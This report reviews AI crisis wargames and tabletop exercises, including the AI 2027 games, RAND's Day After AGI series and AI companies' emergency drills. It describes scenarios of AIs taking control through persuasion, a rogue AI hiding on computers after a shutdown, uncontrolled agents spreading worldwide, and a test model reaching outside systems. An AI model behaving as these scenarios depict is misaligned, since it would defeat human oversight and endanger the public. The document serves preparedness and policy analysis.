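One player compared two other games they had taken part in, which had opposite outcomes. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI and more competent than that player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

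The player's explanation is that the United States has more bargaining power because it has more computing power and more influence abroad. If it offers a deal and China refuses, the United States goes back to a race that it will probably win, so China gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid of opposing the United States. When China proposes a deal, it has nothing to offer an American government and company that are ahead and don't fear losing control, even if it does better on safety and puts all its resources into closing the gap in computing power.

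Readers can test this argument without the game by asking whether Chinese leaders would really expect to lose the race, or whether Brazil would really be so timid. The two results add very little to it. If the humans had an even chance of winning whichever government was worried, a win with Washington leading and a loss with Beijing leading would still occur a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the organisers played four games of each kind, and the humans won all four with Washington leading and lost all four with Beijing leading, the same assumption would give that result a 1 in 256 chance, and luck would be a poor explanation.

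The worried government may not have been the only difference between the two games. The AI's goals are drawn at random and can be good, bad or mixed, so the humans may have faced an easier AI in the first game. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly in the second by pushing for a deal early, and he wanted to see someone try it. Together, the two games are close to what Elizabeth Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. For a proper comparison, the organisers would have to give the AI the same goals in both games and have the same people play both.

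The second game also produced ideas that don't depend on who won. At one point missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, even more important, because each month's new chips added proportionally more to the remaining stock. If the world's stock equals 20 months of production, a month's output adds 5% to it, or 10% if half the stock has been destroyed. A defence ministry could use this point even if it doubted everything else about the game.

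### Can a person play a superintelligence?

Adler objected that a real superintelligence would have better plans than he did. This problem grows as the game goes on. In the first round, the AI is only somewhat better than people at certain kinds of work, so a clever player can imitate it reasonably well. By the last round, it should be finding moves that nobody in the room could think of.

The players and the facilitator know that the AI is supposed to be brilliant, so they may let it succeed at things nobody can explain. This could offset the advantage the humans get from facing a weaker opponent than they would in reality. In the game with the worried Chinese government, the AIs gained control largely through persuasion, before they were superhuman at it. Every important person needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs used each quarrel between humans to advance their own goals. The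 player who described this wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

The outcome of an exercise can depend heavily on such assumptions, as a session in Washington shows. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the blog The Real AI, describes an exercise based on *AI 2027* whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. When the AI openly went rogue, the players responded very firmly by unplugging the servers internationally, but this took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and at the end the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people or doing something they would never think of.

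The human players judged that they had lost, but nobody played out how the AI would recover from a few hidden computers after the world had switched off its servers. The result therefore reflects what a well-informed group believes about superintelligence. The slow shutdown is a more useful finding because it concerns human institutions, and officials could check how long it would take to disconnect data centres in several countries. The blog post also points out that the players had switched off every AI that might have helped them against the rogue one, a trade-off that a shutdown plan should address.

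The organisers accept that they are guessing, and *AI 2027* compares the task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They argue that stopping at "the AI finds a way to win" would throw away much of the project's value, and that the exercises forced them to be far more concrete than people usually are in such discussions. In chess, however, a novice who can't guess a grandmaster's moves still knows who will win, while it is disputed whether an AI would beat humanity from a given position. Being concrete can't settle that dispute, but it can expose steps that somebody has to defend, such as how the AI gets money, who gives it access to a data centre and which official could have refused.

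Another objection is that one player can't represent the vast number of AIs that would really be involved. Kokotajlo told the senators that companies with automated research would have swarms of AIs hundreds of times larger than the swarm of roughly a thousand that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of the two-game comparison expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, since copies of one model can have different instructions.

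Someone who had been in the game replied that it did try to represent this. The AI player had copies with different instructions come into conflict, and during a power struggle inside an American company it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote those instructions. But the five largest groups of AIs held something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Treating the world as a few large AI factions is reasonable if that concentration is realistic, but would be misleading if many companies and countries had comparable systems.

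### Quick rulings and a shorter game

The facilitator's job in this exercise is hard because players may propose almost anything and need an answer within minutes, whereas Intelligence Rising settles many actions with scores and dice. One player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies and felt that the game was limited by how little time the facilitator had to improvise them. If the president orders a secret inspection of the leading company, the facilitator has to decide right away whether the inspectors understand what they find. The facilitator's own beliefs about AI also matter, as in other free-form games, and the facilitator of the session Adler joined was from the team that wrote the forecast.

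The same player had also tried a different AI wargame with a similar format that took an hour and a half, and thought it had taught them "maybe" about as much as the AI Futures game of more than six hours. The complaint about improvised rulings applied to both. This is one person's impression, and Gruetzemacher's attempts to shorten Intelligence Rising drastically did not work, so it isn't proof that the long version wastes time. But it suggests trying several short games in place of a long one, since the same number of people could play four 90-minute games in six hours. A novice may need the long version to absorb the scenario, but an organiser who wants to know whether an outcome depends on the players, the facilitator or the AI's goals would learn more from four short games than from one long one.

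### What the outcomes add up to

The organisers describe the results only in general terms. Most games end with someone developing superintelligence. Sometimes governments pay too little attention and cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

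Some of these results follow from the set-up. Cyberattacks are to be expected when the starting scenario includes a successful theft, and the share of games with a misaligned AI depends partly on the odds the organisers chose for the dice. How the human players behaved would be more informative, but the project does not appear to have published a tally of outcomes as of December 2026. Even a simple table would help if it listed the AI's goals in each game, whether anyone tried to pause, when the humans first suspected the AI and how the game ended. With over 30 games, it might show whether players who suspect a misaligned AI usually stop it or carry on.

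Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. They are closer to real decisions about AI than most Intelligence Rising players were. A researcher at an AI company knows how its safety team reports a concern, and a congressional staffer knows how long it takes to arrange a hearing. But the organisers haven't reported whether these players made different choices from other players.

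Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues list tabletop exercises among the things that informed their second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They present the scenario as a recommendation, not as their best guess about the future. They argue that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

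An exercise can put a proposal under similar pressure, because other players will look for ways around it. The game that the humans easily won used a scenario similar to this plan, but it assumed a president who already wanted a pause and was competent enough to get one. The win is mildly encouraging about what such a president could achieve, though it doesn't help estimate how likely a real president is to try.

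## RAND's Day After AGI exercises with US officials

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put all the players on the same side, usually as advisers to the US president in the first days of an AI crisis, and give them two hours to work out what the president should do. Nobody plays China or the AI, so these are tabletop exercises rather than wargames, though RAND often calls them games. In the AI Futures Project's game, by contrast, players act for rival governments, companies and an AI.

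### Two hours as the president's advisers

The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which cabinet secretaries and agency heads meet without the president to coordinate foreign and military policy and decide what to recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND imitates such a meeting. Ten to 16 players take the seats, and the facilitator chairs the discussion as the National Security Advisor.

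The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what they want to achieve and weigh courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drafted. In the second turn, the expert gives an update, usually bad news. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or made it milder.

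RAND writes the scenario for both turns beforehand, so turn 2 is much the same however good or bad the players' advice was in turn 1. Scripting the game this way avoids the improvised rulings that one player complained about in the AI Futures game, but players never find out what their choices would have led to.

The scenarios are normally set 12 to 18 months ahead, and anything the scenario doesn't change stays as it is today, so players can't assume that someone has fixed the power grid or set up a new agency. Players do only light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate the current secretary. The results are therefore closer to what informed people think the office should do than to what its current holder would do.

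A notetaker sorts the discussion into key issues (the judgments on which the players' advice depended), capabilities the players wished the government had, and playbooks they wished someone had written. If a player asks whether officials could stop delivery drones without also stopping ambulances, the notetaker might record a key issue (which machines can officials shut down separately?), a capability (a way to switch those machines off) and a playbook (who gives the order, and in what sequence). RAND's notetakers include needs like these even when the discussion only implies them. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs. The findings therefore depend partly on the analysts' interpretation, and Smith and colleagues don't report whether two analysts given the same notes would draw up the same list.

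### Why RAND plans for the day after

The series is based on the view that US policy on AGI will probably develop in response to crises and incidents, rather than mainly through policies made in advance. Smith and colleagues hold this view because AGI's effects could be very large and the form they will take is very uncertain. If they are right, it helps to work out beforehand what officials will want to know and have available in a crisis.

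In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) give three examples of events that disrupted a president's foreign policy. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. They write that policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

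The examples show that events can overturn a strategy, but not how often, since Chorev and Predd chose cases in which this happened. All three cases are also about foreign policy, and governments have more chances to act early on a technology that companies are building in their own country. The exercises can still be worthwhile if RAND's premise isn't entirely right, because a contingency plan takes little effort compared with the harm a crisis could do. The danger is that officials take the premise as a reason to wait. In Intelligence Rising, early agreements to slow down sometimes held, but no team ever showed restraint at the last moment.

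### Robot Insurgency, from the attack to the agents

RAND began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set it in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, but the government can't work out who is behind them. The players have to consider who did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that may be involved.

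Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own) carried out the attack, and that nobody controls them. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in every group said the United States would need other countries' help, including China's. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the officials couldn't trust the lines they would use to ask for help.

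Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement on what civilians should do. Some players favoured a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to get through the crisis. A written plan could settle this question in advance, since the arguments on both sides would be much the same before a crisis.

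### Who advised the imaginary president

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, making small changes to the story and the courses of action. Smith and colleagues break down the players as follows, and this report adds the totals.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
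| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in run 4. In the other three runs, officials made up 6 of 39 players, or about 15%, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. But the officials included former deputy secretaries, and in two of the groups senior principals played roles they knew from direct experience. That is much closer to the real meeting than having a student play a president, as in Intelligence Rising.

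RAND invited people from the departments of Defense (now also called the Department of War), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. Smith and colleagues don't list Homeland Security, which includes the cybersecurity agency CISA. This seems an odd gap for a scenario about attacks on American water and power. When the players wanted to know which infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors and found they needed more detail. Someone from CISA might have been able to tell them what was already available.

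### Why everything depended on who did it

In every run, the players' advice in turn 1 depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response, meant to deter China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want a broad international coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help.

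The response suited to China conflicts most sharply with the responses suited to the other two suspects. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort to lock down networks could probably go ahead together, because both treat Beijing as a partner. The advisers therefore most urgently need to know whether the Chinese government ordered the attack. Learning that an AI carried it out doesn't fully answer that, because a state may have built the AI and then used it deliberately or lost control of it. The players recognised this and asked for ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

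An invented example shows how much a reliable answer could be worth. Suppose the advisers think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible, a 10% chance that terrorists are, and a 30% chance that a rogue AI is. They score the harm from each response from 0 to 100.

| Response | China did it (60%) | Terrorists did it (10%) | Rogue AI did it (30%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
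| Ask China for help | 70 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Find out first, then choose | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20, plus the cost of waiting |

The advisers think China is the most likely culprit, but mobilising looks no better than asking for help because a mistake would be so damaging. Knowing who was responsible would reduce the expected harm by 30 points. If each day of waiting adds 5 points, an investigation is worth waiting for only if it takes less than six days, so the week between the two turns would be slightly too long. The players' emphasis on rapid attribution therefore makes sense.

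The players also looked for no-regret actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Such steps also give investigators more time. If the steps cut the daily loss from waiting in the invented example from 5 points to 3, the advisers could wait up to ten days.

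Some of these "no-regret" steps can still do harm. Isolating a data centre is useful whoever the attacker is, but it may also disconnect a hospital or a bank. The players worried about such side effects and wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. They were more willing to accept disruptive measures when they feared another attack, so a wrong forecast of further attacks could itself lead to a lot of damage.

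### The missing switch, laboratory and plan

Players in all four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. To shut machines down selectively, officials would need to know which are in use, which are vulnerable and whom to call at each company. Many robots come from abroad, so some of the calls would go to foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who controls a machine's software might disable a software switch. Groups that discussed shutdown switches while backcasting raised concerns about security and civil rights. They also questioned whether the government could work with so many companies.

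The government also lacked a way to study the AI quickly. Players wanted to capture copies of it, assess the threat and develop countermeasures, but many noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies. They weren't sure whether the government should build its own team or arrange for AI companies to help in an emergency. Either way, the government would need private companies to cooperate, because the owners of the affected networks hold much of the information about what the AI is doing.

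The third gap was the lack of a response plan. Players wanted one for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they said the United States had neither thought through nor built what this required. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, secure communications, a back channel to China about rogue AI, options for deterring states that might exploit the crisis, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

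Some of these requests conflict. In every run, at least some players thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and they wanted a plan for developing it quickly during the crisis. That work needs large data centres and uncompromised models, but the shutdown plan might take the same data centres offline. Players in the Washington session based on *AI 2027* had a similar problem when they switched off every AI that might have helped them. A useful playbook would name the facilities to keep running and describe how to check that they are uncompromised.

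### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of a scenario that doesn't involve an attack. In turn 1, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

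The players needed to judge whether either claim was believable. A company that wants public support has a reason to exaggerate, and a government that can't test the system has to take the company's word or ignore it. Their judgment mattered because players often favoured investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and they discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

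The players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Robot Insurgency makes this disagreement more pressing, because players there badly wanted China's cooperation. A government that had spent the previous year trying to block China's AI progress might struggle to get it.

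### Pandemics, lost jobs and leaders outside government

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons.

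Players debated whether AI only strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. If AI mostly speeds up the work of trained biologists, governments can watch a fairly small number of people and laboratories. If it lets untrained people make a virus, there are far too many people to watch, and restricting the models matters more. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in either case because it would help against any new virus, including a natural one.

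The largest set of runs consists of 26 games in which advanced AI severely disrupts the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), which RAND published in November 2026, combines observations from these games. Players had to prepare for a period in which the economy, public trust in institutions and control of the technology might all break down. The other scenarios in the series open with a sudden attack or announcement instead.

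For the Business and Civil Society scenario, RAND replaced the president's advisers with leaders from outside government, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) also consider what people outside government can do, drawing on five RAND-designed exercises, interviews and a literature review. They suggest that insurers, investors and large customers reward AI developers for managing risks well, and that even a small company using AI should name a responsible executive, list its uses of AI and let people override important automated decisions. Much of this could start without a new law. It is hard to tell how much of the advice came from the exercises rather than the interviews or literature.

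Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, was among those still awaiting an after-action report when Rich Girven of RAND described the programme in October 2025.

### The same method in Berlin, The Hague and Paris

RAND Europe has used the format with other governments, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members, probably about as many officials as all four runs of Robot Insurgency combined.

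In turn 1, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out many cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and harming a national champion, but the government has some influence over it. In turn 2, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The players' influence over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

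This is a clever use of the second turn because it removes the solution that players are most likely to have chosen. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds for that decision agreed in advance. They also wanted to be able to evaluate AI models themselves, since they had to rely on what the developer told them. They noted that a government can demand more information from a company it funds or buys from, and it could put such terms in a contract before a crisis.

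### How much the discussions can establish

The programme has grown quickly. Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the economic scenarios together cover 46 runs.

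If players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency say they don't know how to shut down infected machines, that gap is unlikely to be peculiar to one group. The players in run 4 were all current or former officials and those in run 3 were mostly junior analysts, so a need that came up in both runs doesn't depend on one type of player. But Smith and colleagues mostly pool their findings, so readers can't see whether the officials recommended anything different from the analysts. More runs of the same kind can't show whether either group would predict a real committee's choices.

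Repeating the exercise also can't remove the effects of its design. The designers hid the attacker's identity in turn 1 and asked the players to consider attribution, so players were bound to discuss it in every run. The differences between the recommended responses are more informative, because they came from the players. Similarly, anyone who spends an hour facing AI agents that have spread around the world will probably want a way to counterattack. The research team says it deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control of AI because the harm could be very large. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the exercise can't be used to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

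Players also didn't have to choose between their requests. They could ask for a backup of the food distribution system without giving up a team of AI analysts. Smith and colleagues note that their list of what players raised isn't exhaustive. Intelligence Rising forces players to choose by allowing two policy actions per round. RAND could give the committee a fixed budget at the end and ask what it would buy.

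The method's main limitation is that it collects what players said they needed without testing whether it would work. Players may be right that they need a shutdown capability, but because turn 2 is written in advance, the exercise can't show whether a shutdown would have contained the agents. A shutdown might have failed or caused more deaths than the attack. Finding out would take technical tests and rehearsals with the companies that run the machines.

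Smith and colleagues propose running RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise again with players who can attribute the attack quickly, or in a version where the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They would also give players a draft playbook to criticise. If players who could attribute the attack quickly still argued for an hour without reaching a decision, that would be a good reason to doubt that attribution was the main obstacle. As of December 2026, RAND does not appear to have published such a comparison.

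### Who pays, and what has changed in Washington

RAND initiated the Robot Insurgency research and paid for it from its operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight donors or advisers behind the gifts: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several of these donors also fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI.

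RAND says on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations. It also screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them, names its funders and has reports peer reviewed. Two colleagues reviewed *Robot Insurgency*. These safeguards make it less likely that a donor could change a conclusion, but they have less effect on the choice of subject, because donors who worry about rogue AI are more likely to support a centre that studies it. A reader who thinks the risk is exaggerated can still use the finding about attribution, since it would also apply to an attack by people.

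As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a US plan, office or law that came out of the exercises, though there are signs that RAND's ideas have reached lawmakers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND vice president Jim Mitre (2025) urged a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 to have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough, but he did not mention the exercises. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting at which Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed "no regrets" actions on AGI with experts from RAND and elsewhere. The phrase also appears in the Robot Insurgency report, but it is common in policy circles, and the Federation did not link the meeting to the exercises.

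The format makes it easy for the exercises to lead to no changes. RAND has no authority to assign owners and deadlines within a federal agency, as FEMA's doctrine calls for, and its players come from several departments and research organisations and leave after two hours. The Robot Insurgency report recommends a back channel to China without naming an official who should open it. Officials who played may have changed their departments' plans afterwards, but the public would be unlikely to hear about it. RAND could ask former players a year later whether their departments had acted on any of the gaps they found, and publish the answers without names.

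## Exercises run by AI companies and by governments

A company or government that runs an exercise with its own staff can start fixing the problems it finds right away, whereas RAND has to rely on officials to use its findings. But outsiders know much less about these internal exercises, because companies run theirs in private.

### Rehearsing a public revolt

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an October article on the news site Axios, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately gaming out how the public and politicians would turn on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. The cause could be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal tests, or a person who misuses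 a model already on sale. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that the company doesn't treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the November midterms, would move fast to shut down AI. But the planners also expected Congress to struggle with the technology, and a slowdown in AI investment to hurt a fragile economy. Nobody could withdraw the open-weight models that people had already downloaded. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of new regulation now, but they want to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a disaster.

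An exercise of this sort rehearses a company's political response. A company could learn from it that it has no position on the "kill switch" that a bipartisan bill would require for advanced AI. To rehearse halting a model, the players would have to settle who can order the stop at two in the morning, how much evidence that person needs, which customers lose service and what happens if the chief executive disagrees. A company could handle the politics very well and still be very bad at halting a model. Halting matters more to the public, because stopping a model in time might prevent the disaster, while a lobbying plan mostly helps the company afterwards. Companies may also run halting exercises that have not been reported.

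### OpenAI's yearly drill

OpenAI once publicly committed to drills that could have covered a halt. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out rules for managing catastrophic risks, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The company wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by practising default responses to foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted to stress-test those responses against the pressures of its own business and culture, so it had evidently considered that these pressures might interfere. An internal Safety Advisory Group would call for the drills, and the Preparedness team would manage them.

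One of the document's example scenarios could almost serve as a script for a tabletop exercise. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way to prompt a model, and forecasts that a model still in training will reach "critical" cyber risk within six months. The team requests a fast-track review. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the CEO agrees, and the company stops training the model until it has adequate protections. The board lets the decision stand, and an outside auditor confirms that the protections work.

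Everyone in that story agrees, so a facilitator would have to add the pressures OpenAI was worried about, such as a rival's launch next week, a large customer waiting for the model, and a CEO who thinks the forecast is wrong.

OpenAI dropped the yearly drill in April 2025. The company explains in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it is giving drills lower priority and moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. It calls this approach more durable.

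| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | Lower priority than continuous red-teaming |
| Who can request an emergency review | The Preparedness team | "We", with no team named |
| What happens at the Critical level | No further development until protections reduce the risk to High, except for safety work | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
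| Who makes the final decision | The CEO or a delegate, and the board can overrule | The same |

OpenAI has a point that drills can go out of date, since it releases models often and a drill held in January may not fit the model it releases in June. But red-teaming and drills test different things. A red team can find that users can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, but not what the CEO will do on hearing this two days before a launch.

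These rules let the CEO accept remaining risks and decide without the advisory group, so a great deal depends on the CEO's judgement. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in their paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. It seems a mistake to drop the one commitment to practise making such decisions under pressure.

OpenAI's statement to Axios shows that it still holds "preparedness exercises" of some kind, but the company didn't say how often or whether they include halting a model. It is also unclear who would run them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

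### A real halt in August 2026

OpenAI soon faced a situation close to its 2023 example. During internal cyber tests, an unreleased model accessed systems outside the company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

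OpenAI paused even without a yearly drill, but a drill might have exposed a gap in its framework much earlier. The 2025 framework requires a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still working on the update. If staff had played through a Critical result in 2025, someone would probably have asked what the company had to do to end the halt, which the framework didn't specify.

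*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, after the pause, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and how to investigate a model that misbehaves.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rival in the room

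Anthropic's promise was more specific than OpenAI's. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for more capable models, the company said it would run exercises to check that it was ready for incidents such as pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, a security breach involving model weights, and severe "jailbreaks", which trick a released model into ignoring its safety rules.

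Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2026) reported in February that Anthropic used to pause development of potentially dangerous models, but will no longer do so if a competitor has released a comparable or better one. In 2025, OpenAI similarly allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

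Under both policies, staff may have to assess a rival's model before they know what their own rules require. An exercise to rehearse this would need a second team, or at least an inject announcing a competitor's release. The players might have a day to decide whether the rival's model was comparable, with little information beyond the competitor's publicity.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would test models for early warning signs and draw up a response plan once a model showed them. A plan written that late can fit the model closely, but staff have little to rehearse before then.

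As of December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have published an after-action report from a crisis exercise. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a simulated theft of model weights would help real thieves. A company could still publish how many exercises it held, whether the CEO took part and what share of the corrective actions it had completed.

### Thirty years of cyber-disaster scenarios

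Sean Lawson, who writes about the politics of cybersecurity, thinks the companies are repeating an old pattern. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes how people present a cyber catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that officials in Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens them into acting first. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

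The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan saw it early and wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views. RAND adopted the phrase in the 1990s for a method of running exercises, and uses it again in its AGI series. In a 1996 RAND scenario, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson points out that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

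Over the same decades, other organisers staged cyber disasters in secret, on live television and in films that were little more than marketing for security vendors. Lawson suspects that the AI companies' exercises are also a kind of marketing, aimed at Congress. He says such stories often backfire.

Lawson is right about the evidence. If 20 executives believe a disaster is likely, write a scenario in which it happens, and then tell a reporter they are preparing for it, readers encounter the same belief three times but get no more evidence than the executives started with. Curi reports that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. Those insiders have a stake in the subject, and anyone can check their forecast in October 2027.

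The Iranian example is weaker because one country's poor results with cyberattacks don't show what attackers can do with much better tools. There is now some direct evidence about those tools. A hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, and an OpenAI model reached outside systems during a test. These incidents show that AI can help attackers and can get past its developer's controls, but not that someone is about to cut off a country's water.

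More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an August open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, according to a report in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell cyberdefence, so they may have a commercial interest in the warning.

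The case for preparing doesn't depend on who is right about the odds. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important even when nobody knows what will happen. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $200 billion disaster, and a good programme of exercises would reduce the damage by 1%. The expected saving is $100 million (0.05 × 0.01 × $200 billion), far more than the exercises would cost. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected saving would still be $10 million.

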